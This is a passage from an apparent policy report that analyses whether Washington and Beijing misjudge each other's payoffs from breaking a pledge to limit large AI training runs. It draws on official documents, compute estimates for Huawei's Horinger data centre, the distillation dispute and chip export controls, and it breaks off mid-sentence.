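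Training can have a similar effect even when people have nothing to gain. In one experiment that Jervis describes, advanced students of police administration saw more violence in ambiguous pictures than beginners did. In another, business executives who were asked to consider a case from the whole company's perspective still gave answers that reflected their own departments. Jervis suspected that diplomats become alert to aggression in the same way. British Foreign Office officials overestimated German aggressiveness before 1914, but the same wariness served people with professional experience of foreign affairs well in the 1930s, when they were more likely than others to oppose appeasement.

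There is some survey evidence of career pressure. Cerny and Truex (2024) interviewed more than 50 people in Washington's foreign policy community and surveyed nearly 500 American foreign policy and national security professionals about China. About a quarter of those surveyed reported professional pressure to sound more hawkish. Many feared that colleagues would think them naive, or compromised by their experience in China and ties to it, and some spoke of "hawkflation". But Cerny and Truex also found a noticeable diversity of views rather than a rigid consensus. Their results show that people feel pressure over what they say, but not that this pressure has changed what most of them believe. Even so, a minister who hears only what people are willing to say may not be able to tell whether they believe it.

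The evidence that companies do the same is mainly informed opinion. Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the consultancy Albright Stonebridge Group, told The Wire China that Washington and defence technology firms such as Palantir and Anduril reinforced each other's views, which made it hard to discuss China's intentions seriously. Eric Sayers of the American Enterprise Institute was among those who disputed that groupthink was a danger. Firms that sell weapons have an obvious reason to stress the threat, but people who already fear China may also be more likely to found such firms. Consultants who advise companies doing business in China have interests too. These interests are a reason to check each side's claims, but they are little evidence of whether the claims are true.

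### Why awareness is a poor remedy

Telling people about a bias does not reliably remove it. Renshon described two experiments in Harvard Magazine's *Willing to War*. In one, negotiators who had learned about overconfidence became less overconfident and did much better than those who had not. In the other, making people more aware of the fundamental attribution error made them commit it more.

Trying harder to imagine the rival's point of view can also go wrong. In *Perceiving a Competitor*, a monograph on how Americans and Chinese people perceive their surroundings and each other, Abbe (2026) points to risks in perspective taking and empathy, which people often recommend as cures for misperception. One familiar danger is mirror imaging, in which an analyst imagines what he would want in the rival's place. An American who asks what he would do in Xi Jinping's position may describe an American's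 preferences instead of Xi's.

Jervis preferred to change how governments handle evidence. He wanted officials to write down in advance what would count against their view of a rival, so that they would notice it. He also wanted them to give someone the job of proving the unpopular view, ideally someone who believed it. In 1962, several ships with unusually large hatches sailed for Cuba riding high in the water, a sign that their cargo was bulky but light. Jervis thought that only an analyst determined to prove that Moscow would take great risks was likely to notice that the cargo was probably missiles. An analyst determined to prove that a rival wanted an agreement might also notice evidence that others had missed.

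## Does Washington overestimate what Beijing would gain from defecting?

American officials and advisers have written much about what China would gain by leading in AI, but very little about what Beijing would do if the United States held back. T, Beijing's payoff from breaking a pledge that the United States keeps, depends on the value of a lead, but also on how likely cheating is to produce one and how much harm Beijing expects from a badly tested system. Beijing would compare T with R, its payoff if both sides kept the pledge.

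Suppose Beijing values a decisive lead at 10, a failed attempt to get one at 0, and mutual restraint at 3. If secret training had an even chance of producing the lead, the expected payoff from cheating, T, would be 5, and Beijing would cheat. If the chance were one in ten, T would be 1, and Beijing would keep a pledge that it trusted Washington to keep. An American analyst who valued the lead correctly but overestimated the chance of achieving it could therefore mistake an assurance type for an exploiter type.

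### What American documents attribute to Beijing

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. The commissioners wrote in their final report, in March 2021, that China had the power, talent and ambition to become the world's AI leader within ten years. They expected Beijing to gain economic and military strength from that lead, and a digital surveillance system it could export. Their evidence was mostly China's published plans, its spending, its researchers and its existing surveillance of its own people.

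The commissioners opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, partly because they expected Russian and Chinese promises to be empty. But they wanted Washington to ask both countries to commit to human control of nuclear launches, so they evidently thought some promises from Beijing were worth having.

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which also advises Congress, saw a much larger prize in AI in November 2024. Its top recommendation, MeriTalk reported, was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, which it defined as systems at least as good as people at every kind of mental task. The comparison implies an enormous T, the payoff from defecting, since the first state to get AGI might hold something like a nuclear monopoly. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the chief executive of Palantir, argued that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological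 change have often shifted the balance of power. That may be true, but it would be true whether or not China was trying to build AGI. The commission inferred that China was, much as the original Manhattan Project began with an inference that Germany was pursuing a bomb, but critics complained that the commission had little evidence.

The commission's 2025 report claimed more broadly that whoever led in quantum computing and AI would "control the encryption of the digital economy" and achieve breakthroughs in materials, energy and medicine, according to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025). This again describes what any leader would gain, without identifying any gains specific to Beijing.

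By 2026 the commission's research pointed to a different kind of gain, from industrial data. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026) describes how China's freely available models, as they spread through its factories, help it collect data that nobody else has. The paper warns that China could build this advantage even if the United States succeeded in limiting China's computing power for training. When the commission released another report in August, vice-chair Mike Kuiken called a national data strategy the report's most important recommendation, according to the Chinese news site Guancha, citing Reuters. USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) has a chapter on China's bid to control AI technology "from wafer to weights", meaning from chips to finished models.

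If the newer account is right, Beijing could get much of what it wants from AI without a secret giant training run. It could comply with a cap on training and still put robots in its factories. That would reduce the difference between T and R for a training pledge, though the commission did not draw this conclusion.

The commission has had trouble testing its views in person. Kuiken led its first delegation to China in seven years at the end of July 2026 and could not get many of the meetings it wanted. According to Guancha, the analyst Denis Simon said that Beijing regards the commission as a participant in policy, not a neutral fact-finder, and sees little to gain from letting technology executives speak frankly to it.

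The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 described a race for "global dominance" in which the country with the largest AI ecosystem would set the world's standards and gain the economic and military benefits. It said Beijing was interested in influencing those standards, citing, among other evidence, Chinese companies' efforts to shape international rules on facial recognition and surveillance. A country can survive losing a race for customers and standards. The plan did not examine how Beijing weighed the dangers of AI against these benefits.

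American intelligence agencies said in their 2025 threat assessment that China had a national strategy to displace the United States as the "most influential AI power by 2030", according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won’t Be Won by the Best Model* reports that the 2026 assessment also said Beijing aimed to displace the United States by 2030.

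Gabbard (2026) called China "the most capable competitor" in AI when she presented that assessment to the Senate as director of national intelligence (*DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*). This is a judgement about capabilities. On Taiwan, she separated capabilities from preferences, saying that China was developing the ability to take the island by force but probably preferred to get it without a war. She drew no such distinction for AI. Some critics think the intelligence agencies are too mild. The National Interest (2026) praised their work on AI but complained that they hedged on the most pressing threats.

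The Pentagon's annual reports on China's armed forces are more specific. They describe Chinese plans to use AI to find weak points in the networks that connect American forces and to strike those points quickly and precisely. The evidence comes largely from Chinese military writings and weapons programmes. The payoff the reports attribute to Beijing is an advantage in a war with the United States, most likely over Taiwan.

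Two congressional investigations in November 2026 attributed still broader aims to Beijing. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party concluded that Beijing "wants control of the full AI stack, not just competitive applications", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Congressional Committee accuses China of using smuggling and industrial* (2026). The committee thought such control would strengthen the Chinese military and help the country withstand foreign pressure. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) examined open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and found that Beijing was deliberately using them to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. It cited state policy and state capital as support, and put some of its evidence in a classified annex. Wanting to withstand foreign pressure is consistent with an assurance type that fears the United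 States, but fear alone does not as easily explain wanting to make other countries dependent.

### Where the 2030 goal comes from

Lin (2026) wrote in *Forged in a Knife Fight* that China's plan to lead in AI by 2030 is "a fixture of practically every Congressional briefing" on the subject. The goal comes from the New Generation AI Development Plan, which China's cabinet, the State Council, issued in July 2017. It called for China to match the world's advanced level by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025, and reach a world-leading level in AI theory, technology and applications by 2030, when the core AI industry was to be worth more than 1 trillion yuan.

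The plan also calls for China to become "the world's primary AI innovation centre" by 2030, as English translations usually put it. Chinese has no articles, and *zhuyao* can mean "main" or "major", so "a major centre" is also a possible translation. Neither version mentions displacing the United States. Americans infer that goal, and the inference is partly fair, since the two countries could hardly both lead in everything. But a country can want the best AI industry in the world without wanting to break a limit on the riskiest models.

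Later policies have put more weight on using AI. The State Council's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 aims for more than 70 per cent adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. It covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 gives priority to "embodied AI", mainly robots, and calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome foreign controls on semiconductors. USCC's *China Bulletin* (2026) describes an emphasis on innovation and productivity over broad economic growth, at a time when the collapse of the property market had left domestic demand weak. Beijing therefore has an economic reason to want AI in factories that is unrelated to beating the United States.

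A secret programme could exist without appearing in public plans, and some official documents do use a term that can mean AGI. In April 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, the Politburo called for attention to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng* and, in the same sentence, to preventing risks. A month later, Beijing's city government issued measures to promote *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The phrase can mean AGI in the American sense, but it can also mean general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot that handles many tasks. Depending on how an analyst translates it, he could read these documents as evidence of a race to AGI or as a reaction to a popular new product.

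### What Xi and Chinese regulators have said about risk

Xi told a Politburo study session in April 2025 that AI brought unprecedented opportunities and risks. He wanted it to be "safe, reliable and controllable", and asked for systems to monitor risks, give early warning and respond to emergencies. He also stressed self-reliance and practical applications. That July, he questioned whether every province needed to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles. A leader who thought AGI would decide the future might still dislike waste, but these remarks do not sound like orders for an all-out mobilisation.

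By "controllable", Xi could mean that people should be able to stop a machine, that the Party should be able to control what the machine tells the public, or that foreigners should not be able to cut off the supply of parts. Chinese officials commonly use the word in the last sense when they discuss technology. Only the first sense, being able to stop a machine, would give Beijing much reason to keep a pledge on dangerous models. Xi's remark at Shenzhen about human control was closer to that sense.

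Chinese rules give firmer evidence, because companies have to spend money obeying them. Since August 2023, firms that offer generative AI to the public have had to follow interim measures. Those whose services could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. Much of the testing concerns political content. A national standards body published a safety framework in September 2025 that also discussed AI escaping human control, but companies are not legally required to follow it.

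Beijing has therefore shown that it will accept some delay and expense for the sake of control, but not that it would slow down research. The interim measures exempt organisations that develop AI without offering it to the public, so a laboratory could train an enormous model for its own use without breaking them, although the example pledge would apply to that model.

### Military AI

China's armed forces have planned for what they call "intelligentised" warfare since at least 2019. They want AI to guide drones, process intelligence faster and help commanders choose targets. These programmes are strong evidence that Beijing would value a military lead, and they would tempt it to exempt the armed forces from outside tests.

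Beijing has been careful in its diplomacy on military AI. In 2018 its diplomats supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons but not on developing them. They defined these weapons narrowly, as machines that nobody could switch off and that evolved beyond human expectations, so the ban might not have covered any weapons China wanted. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, China declined to endorse a statement on responsible military AI that the United States supported. Neither country endorsed the statement issued at the next summit, in Spain in 2026.

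Either type of state might behave like this, but Beijing has not offered to give up any military use of AI that it is known to want, and American analysts are right to treat the military part of T as large. That part matters less for some pledges. Many military tasks, such as steering a drone, do not need the largest models, so a cap on training would not affect them.

### The case that Beijing puts diffusion first

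Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, gave Congress the clearest version of this case. In *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D* (2026), he said the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI" but to use AI to improve manufacturing, health care, science, education and government. Chan argued that China was racing instead to make models cheaper to operate, get more people to use them, and put AI into machines.

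The spending fits this account. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, planned to invest more than $53 billion over three years. According to Chan, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. Cheng's *Report affirms China's AI rise* (2026), published in the state newspaper China Daily, cites Stanford University's AI Index in putting the American investment advantage at 23 to 1. Comparisons like this can miss state money. Chan mentions, for example, a new $138 billion national venture capital fund with robots among its main targets.

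Chinese companies also give away many of their best models, which a government seeking a monopoly on decisive technology would presumably want to keep secret. The House Homeland Security Committee argues that free models create dependence, which China can later turn into money and influence. This could well be true, but spreading the technology would make little sense for a state that expected to win everything by getting to AGI first.

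Chan found a Chinese effort that resembles the Manhattan Project, but its purpose is to make chips. Chinese companies supplied 41 per cent of the country's AI chip market in 2025, while before 2023 Nvidia alone had held 90 per cent or more. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype of the most advanced type of chipmaking machine, although Chan thought commercial use was probably years away. American restrictions gave the effort much of its urgency. A state would do all this whether it wanted only to protect its factories or planned to race for AGI once it had enough chips.

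Scholars have also called China's approach "frugal innovation", "self-reliance" and state-controlled diffusion, according to *China’s Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026). Frugality describes behaviour, and people can be frugal by choice or because they are short of money.

### The case that Beijing is racing as far as its chips allow

That ambiguity is the main weakness in the diffusion case, and its supporters acknowledge it. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the focus on efficiency and adoption both to Beijing's policy and to constraints on the industry. If Chinese developers had as many chips as American ones, they might train models just as large. In that case, Washington could infer from their current priorities only what Beijing can do now, and not what it would choose with more chips.

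Chinese executives have been open about their ambitions. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said in September 2025 that AGI was certain to come and would be only a start, with artificial superintelligence as the final goal. He described three stages: AI that learns from people, AI that acts on their behalf, and AI that improves itself and surpasses them. He also promised that Alibaba would invest more than it had planned. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has also said that his company's goal is AGI.

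Alibaba sells cloud computing, so Wu had a commercial reason to predict that customers would need a lot of it, and a company's goals are not necessarily the state's. But Beijing knew about these ambitions and did not object, though it has shown many times that it can restrain technology companies. At the very least, Chinese leaders do not seem to fear a Chinese superintelligence enough to forbid firms to pursue it.

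Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, argued in *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* that the Chinese state was trying to overtake the United States by 2030 through illegitimate means. He described China as a fast follower whose weaknesses had driven it to copy models, steal technology and sabotage American development. He interpreted these acts as one coordinated campaign, and thought Beijing was also moving towards nationalising its AI industry. According to AEI's *AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up*, he told Congress that stolen technology went directly to China's military, and that Iran had attacked American forces with weapons that used Chinese AI.

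On this view, a pause by the United States would benefit China. Chan put the best Chinese models only "several months or more" behind the American ones, so China might soon catch up if it ignored the pledge. Supporters of this view can add that China has broken technology promises before, and they often cite its 2015 pledge not to steal commercial secrets by hacking.

Part of the disagreement is about timing. Chan described the aims of Chinese policy in 2026, while Mahmood was concerned with what China would do if it had an opportunity. Both could be right if Beijing prioritizes factories now but would change its mind if it saw a chance to take the lead, in which case a pledge would have to hold even after that change.

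### Horinger and the limits of a secret race

How soon a lead could be within reach depends heavily on computing power, which outsiders can estimate more reliably than preferences. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied one of China’s largest AI data centres, which Huawei runs in Inner Mongolia. They work for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends.

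Chips turn electricity into heat, so a building's cooling equipment shows roughly how much power the building can use. Cottier and Bye counted and measured the cooling units in satellite photographs and found four buildings dense enough to hold AI chips, with room for 286 megawatts of computing equipment. They concluded that three of the buildings were running from signs such as water vapour over the cooling towers and the coloured smears left by moving fans. They then used Huawei's estimated chip sales to work out which chips were probably inside.

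The Horinger site has an estimated computing power of about 81,000 "H100-equivalents", meaning as much as 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much. If Colossus 2 could finish a training run in a month, and both sites used their chips equally well, Horinger would need about 14 months for the same run, with a range of about 8 to 32 months.

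China has more computing power than Horinger alone. Huawei had sold about 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026, and Horinger had used about 11 per cent of them by August. At 0.76 of an H100 each, all 907,000 would equal about 690,000 H100s, or roughly three-fifths of Colossus 2. Chinese companies also have older Huawei chips, chips from other Chinese makers, and Nvidia chips bought, smuggled or rented abroad. But a state could not quickly combine all of these for one run, and people would notice if it took them from the companies now using them.

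China is building more AI data centers. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) describes one project, which would use Huawei's newer 950DT chip. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that Horinger will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. The figures behind that projection imply that a 950DT has about half the computing power of an H100, so DeepSeek's cluster would be about as powerful as Horinger is now. Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026) announced the opening of a still larger campus, with a planned capacity of 2 gigawatts. Yet when Cottier and Bye reviewed the leading Chinese sites three months later, they thought only two others were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, so planned power is a poor guide to how many chips are running.

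The national gap in computing power is also wide. The United States had about 75 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China 15 per cent, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia.

These figures suggest that a secret Chinese training run would currently have little chance of producing a sudden, decisive lead. Americans who expect Beijing to leap ahead within weeks of a pause probably overestimate T. The chance would be much higher over two or three years of one-sided American restraint, especially if Chinese researchers found ways to train with less computing power. Beijing would therefore gain much less from breaking a pledge that Washington could leave soon after discovering a breach than from breaking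 one that bound the United States for years.

The same gap makes Chinese compliance hard to interpret. If the two governments capped training runs just below what the largest American data centres could handle, China would give up very little, because few of its developers could reach the cap. Beijing's P − S would be close to zero, and so would its trust threshold. Beijing might also value R highly, since the cap would stop the Americans from pulling further ahead. It could keep such a pledge for years without fearing an AI catastrophe, then break it when its own chips were good enough.

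### The distillation dispute

On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model a very large number of questions and trains a weaker model to give similar answers. The technique is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use it to build competing models. According to Chan, American companies had described campaigns that used networks of accounts to hide who was asking the questions.

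People disagree about how much distillation helps Chinese developers. The House Homeland Security Committee concluded that "much of the PRC's apparent progress" rested on capabilities extracted from American models. Chan considered the distillation campaigns serious but thought they could not fully explain that progress, because distillation can improve a model only so much and Chinese researchers had published real innovations. Reuters reported in November that one unnamed American official considered distillation the main reason the US–China gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

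China has officially defended the practice. In talks with the Americans in July, Chinese officials called it a standard technique, Reuters reported. In August the state newspaper China Daily accused the Americans of doing it too, in its editorial *Washington's acute AI paradox* (2026).

The accusations are weaker evidence about Beijing's preferences than they look. They show that Chinese companies want to catch up, will break an American company's terms to do so, and will hide it, but not that Beijing gave the orders. Beijing also broke no pledge, because it had not promised to stop distillation. A company in an assurance-type state would have much the same commercial reasons to copy a rival's model as one in an exploiter-type state.

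Suppose Washington starts with a 0.6 probability that Beijing is an assurance type. It thinks Chinese companies would distil American models with probability 0.95 if Beijing were an exploiter type and 0.9 if it were an assurance type. Learning that they do would lower the probability that Beijing is an assurance type only to 0.59. Proof that a ministry had planned the campaign might count for more. If Washington thought an exploiter type would plan such a campaign with probability 0.8 and an assurance type with probability 0.5, the probability would fall from 0.6 to 0.48. Beijing's defence of the practice is stronger evidence than the copying alone but weaker than proof of ministry planning, since it shows that the government knows about the copying and is content to let it continue.

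The accusations also suggest that China would gain less by cheating, though people usually use them to argue the opposite. If Chinese progress depends heavily on copying American models, it would slow down when the Americans stopped making better ones. Suppose China is eight months behind and would advance at half its usual speed with nothing new to copy. It would need sixteen months to catch up with an American industry that was standing still, and after that it would have no one to copy. So an analyst who believes that China mostly copies should think it less likely to race ahead during a pause.

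The dispute does give Washington useful evidence about enforcement. Companies that can disguise their use of an American model could also help disguise a training run, and Beijing has shown little interest in stopping the disguised use of American models.

### Known, inferred and unknown payoffs

For a pledge to limit and test large training runs, the evidence about Beijing's payoffs is very uneven.

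| What affects Beijing's payoffs | How well outsiders know it | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Economic value of AI | Known to be high | AI Plus, the five-year plan, spending |
| Military value of AI | Known to be high; inferred for the largest models | Military programmes and doctrine |
| Chance that a secret run would bring a decisive lead | Inferred to be low for now | Computing power, reliance on American models |
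| Cost of holding back alone | Inferred to be low while China lacks chips, then rising | Computing power, the drive for self-sufficiency |
| Fear of losing control of AI | Known to exist; strength unknown | Xi's statements, safety rules |
| Value of mutual restraint | Unknown | No agreement that has tested it |

There is good public evidence that Beijing wants military advantage, industrial strength and freedom from American pressure. The strongest American claim, that Beijing is already racing to AGI because it expects a decisive prize, goes beyond that evidence. Classified intelligence could change this judgement in either direction.

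Washington probably overestimates T, Beijing's payoff from defecting alone, when it assumes that a lone Chinese run would soon bring dominance. But even with a lower T, Beijing is an assurance type only if T is below R, Beijing's payoff from mutual cooperation. Nobody outside the Chinese leadership knows R or how dangerous Xi thinks uncontrolled AI would be.

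## Does Beijing overestimate what Washington would gain from defecting?

Beijing also has to judge whether Washington would gain more by breaking a pledge that China kept (T) than by keeping it too (R). Chinese officials and scholars seldom put the question that way, but they repeatedly write that Washington wants permanent supremacy in AI, that its chip controls exist to contain China, and that its talk of AI safety is partly a way to slow China down. Anyone who believes all three claims will probably estimate a high T.

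### What Beijing says in public

Chinese officials describe AI as a field for cooperation and blame particular Americans for obstructing it. Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said in June 2026 that AI should not become a domain of confrontation among major powers (Zhao, 2026). In September, days after the Washington summit, her colleague Guo Jiakun called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" to AI that benefits everyone (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*, 2026).

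The Communist Party's newspaper, People's Daily, took a similar line on 1 June. It called AI a "new frontier" for cooperation, but accused "some people" in the United States of zero-sum thinking and of using chip controls, investment restrictions and limits on cloud computing as weapons (Tian, 2026, *World does not want 'AI Iron Curtain', China's Communist Party mouthpiece says*). The phrase "some people" let the newspaper attack American policy without attacking Trump, who had visited two weeks earlier.

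The newspaper's English website published a blunter view later that month. People's Daily's *AI for Good* (2026) quotes Li Yan of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank under China's Ministry of State Security. Li said the US government saw AI leadership as central to its global position, and that some Americans were stretching the idea of national security to justify containing China and rally allies against it.

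Texts for Chinese readers are not always harsher. In July a commentary in the newspaper's Chinese-language edition complained that "certain countries" were turning AI governance into a tool for protecting their own advantage, without naming them. It was signed Huan Yu Ping (2026), a pen name the newspaper uses for commentaries on world affairs. Xi was about to open an international AI conference in Shanghai, which may explain the tact.

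### What Chinese scholars write

Cai Cuihong, a professor of American studies at Fudan University, told China Daily's foreign readers in *Shared safety responsibility* (2026) that the two countries shared a responsibility to build guardrails for AI. The article appeared on the day Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May. In August she gave Chinese readers a longer and cooler account in an interview with Guancha.cn, *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026). She said the first Trump administration targeted particular Chinese firms, Biden's targeted everything China needs to train the most capable models, and Trump's second is also trying to get the rest of the world to adopt American chips, models and standards.

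Cai did not think American agencies or companies divided neatly into hawks and doves. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies prepare for the worst case, while the Commerce Department also worries about American firms losing markets. Nvidia wants to keep selling chips to China, and Anthropic supports strict controls on them. But Cai saw a stable consensus that China was the main rival, so Americans argued only about how to compete and what they would sacrifice to do it.

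The two pieces differ mainly in emphasis, since Cai also recommended incident notification and common testing methods to her Chinese readers. The interview was public too, and Fudan put an English translation online. Scholars may tell the Chinese leadership something different in private.

Di Dongsheng of Renmin University, who often meets Chinese officials, made a stronger claim about American motives in a university journal in September 2025. In a translation published as *China's AI Strategy*, Di compares the American pursuit of superintelligence to the Daoist pursuit of immortality. He writes that Americans fear China will reach AGI first and hope to win the whole contest by reaching the "singularity", the point at which machines surpass people and keep improving themselves. Di doubts that the singularity will ever happen and expects the American AI boom to end in a crash. But Washington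 acts on its own beliefs, so if Di is right about them, it sees an enormous payoff from defecting (T), even if the singularity never happens.

Lu Chuanying of Tongji University also thinks AGI is the ultimate goal of the American approach. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, a Tsinghua University collection by Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), Lu writes that the United States began systematically preparing for AGI in 2016, with a report from the Obama White House. But according to that report, general AI was at least decades away and worries about superintelligence should have little effect on current policy. Lu reads documents from three quite different administrations as a ten-year plan, much as some American analysts read every Chinese use of *tongyong rengong zhineng* as evidence of a plan for AGI.

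Other Chinese authors put more weight on shared danger. Xiao Qian, in the same collection, objects to American talk of winning a race, but also warns that a malfunctioning AI system could look like a deliberate attack. Li Yan's own institute published an essay in May arguing that loss of control over AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises, and that only China and the United States together could lead the world towards effective rules. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, an issue of the newsletter AI Safety in China from the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, summarises the essay with several others and notes that none is official policy.

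### Military writing

Elsa Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), a Center for a New American Security study of Chinese military writing, found that the People's Liberation Army's early thinking about AI drew heavily on American programmes. Officers studied the Pentagon's "Third Offset" strategy, an attempt to stay ahead of Russia and China through new technology, and feared that it would open a new gap between the American and Chinese militaries. Liu Guozhi, the general who led the Chinese military's science and technology commission, warned that a country that did not disrupt would be disrupted. Such fear would make cooperating while Washington defected look very dangerous to Beijing. China has since restricted foreign access to many of its academic databases, so outsiders know less about what its officers think now.

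Qi Haotian, who writes on military AI in the Tsinghua collection, thinks neither side will make the first concession. In a security dilemma, two states that only want to be safe frighten each other. Qi says this predicament is worse because both governments also want to use AI to change the balance in their own favour. In this report's terms, each has some of an exploiter type's preferences. Qi also gives Washington credit for restraint. A Pentagon directive requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and senior officials must review some autonomous weapons before anyone develops or fields them.

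### Does Washington want lasting supremacy?

American leaders have said that they want technological dominance. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 is titled *Winning the Race*, and it opens with a statement by Trump calling for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Chinese authors who see continuity between the parties are right, because Biden's officials had the same aim, though they stated it more quietly. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in September 2022 that the United States could no longer be content to stay a couple of generations ahead in technologies such as advanced chips, and had to keep as large a lead as possible.

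Some of the language about an AI race began as an argument against regulation. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told the Senate in 2018 that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. A Chinese analyst who reads such warnings as state strategy is partly mistaking corporate lobbying for government policy, although the US government has since adopted much of the language in its strategy.

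A government could run the whole Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025, and still keep a pledge to test its largest models. The programme's stated purpose is to speed up research in fields such as energy, materials and biology, and Washington announced it openly. It may still look at first like the secret race that Beijing might fear, because Trump's order compares it to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition and tells the Department of Energy to combine government supercomputers, scientific data and AI models. Lu counts it as part of the American path to AGI.

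A Pentagon strategy for military AI is better evidence for the Chinese view. In it, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the armed forces in January 2026 that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning systems that do not quite do what people intend. If the whole government weighed the risks this way, it would gain little from mutual restraint. An official who took the strategy literally would look for ways to exempt military models from outside tests.

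Bessent's remark in November that American laboratories must keep their lead is harder to interpret. He had made a similar point in May, when he said the two countries could talk about AI because the United States was ahead. *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, 2026), written by three research assistants at Fudan, summed this up as "leadership enables dialogue". The model of Roussel and colleagues gives this argument some support, although it sounds like an excuse to go on racing. Suppose one state would have a 73 per cent chance of winning if both paused, with the winner taking everything and the other assumptions unchanged. The leader will pause alongside its rival if uncontrolled superintelligence would be at least 0.4 times as bad as victory would be good, but the state behind will do so only if it would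 be at least 2.8 times as bad. A large American lead could therefore make Washington more willing to keep a pledge and Beijing less willing. An assurance type would be as likely to make Bessent's remark as an exploiter type that wanted to win.

### Chip controls seen from Beijing

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022. American officials called the approach a "small yard" with a "high fence", meaning strict controls on a few technologies with military uses. Cai complains that Washington kept expanding the controls, adding high-bandwidth memory, more equipment and software. She concludes that they now aim at the whole process by which China could develop leading AI, and American officials would hardly dispute that narrow point.

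The broader claim, that Washington wants to hold back China's development in general, fits less well with the chip sales it approved in 2026. By May the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips each, according to a Reuters report that the Fudan researchers cite. The H200 has about the same raw computing power as the H100, so 750,000 of them would have had roughly two-thirds of the computing power of Colossus 2, and slightly more than all the 910C chips Huawei had sold by the end of March.

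But hardly anyone in China bought the chips, and the two sides disagree about why. Bessent said in November that it was because China was trying to build its own chip industry, AsiaOne reported. Trump had said much the same in May, and the Fudan researchers objected at the time that such explanations risked mistaking effect for cause. Under the American terms, Washington would take a share of the revenue and the chips would pass through the United States for testing, which raised Chinese fears of tampering. China would also have had to accept American authority over its supply. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had given Beijing another reason for suspicion in July 2025, when he told CNBC that the United States should sell Chinese developers enough chips to get them "addicted" to American technology. Chinese officials could therefore see both a refusal to sell and an offer to sell as attempts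 at control.

The rule on remote access, which targets the overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent chips, came out on 16 November 2026 and took effect three days later, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. According to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), it requires licences for advanced chips going to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, where the Commerce Department saw a high risk of diversion to China. The law firm Morrison Foerster adds that it also requires licences for chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

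Guo, the Foreign Ministry spokesman, said the rule went against the two sides' common understandings. The Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Yet no published text from the summits contains an American promise to stop tightening chip controls. Beijing treated the rule as a breach of the spirit of the talks, while Washington thought it was closing a loophole in a policy it had never agreed to give up. American complaints about distillation have the same weakness, because China never promised to stop it.

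American officials who see chips as military goods regard the rule as protection, but it slows Chinese developers whatever Washington intended. The Business Times reported in November, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese laboratory Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. The rule is therefore good evidence that Washington wants to slow Chinese AI. But an assurance type, which prefers mutual restraint to defecting, might also want that while it had no pledge to rely on.

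The timing could mislead Beijing further. Suppose a Chinese analyst starts with a 0.6 probability that Washington is an assurance type, and thinks an exploiter type would issue such a rule just before a summit with probability 0.6. If the analyst believes that the White House coordinates everything, an assurance type would surely have waited, so the probability for that type might be only 0.2. Trust would then fall to

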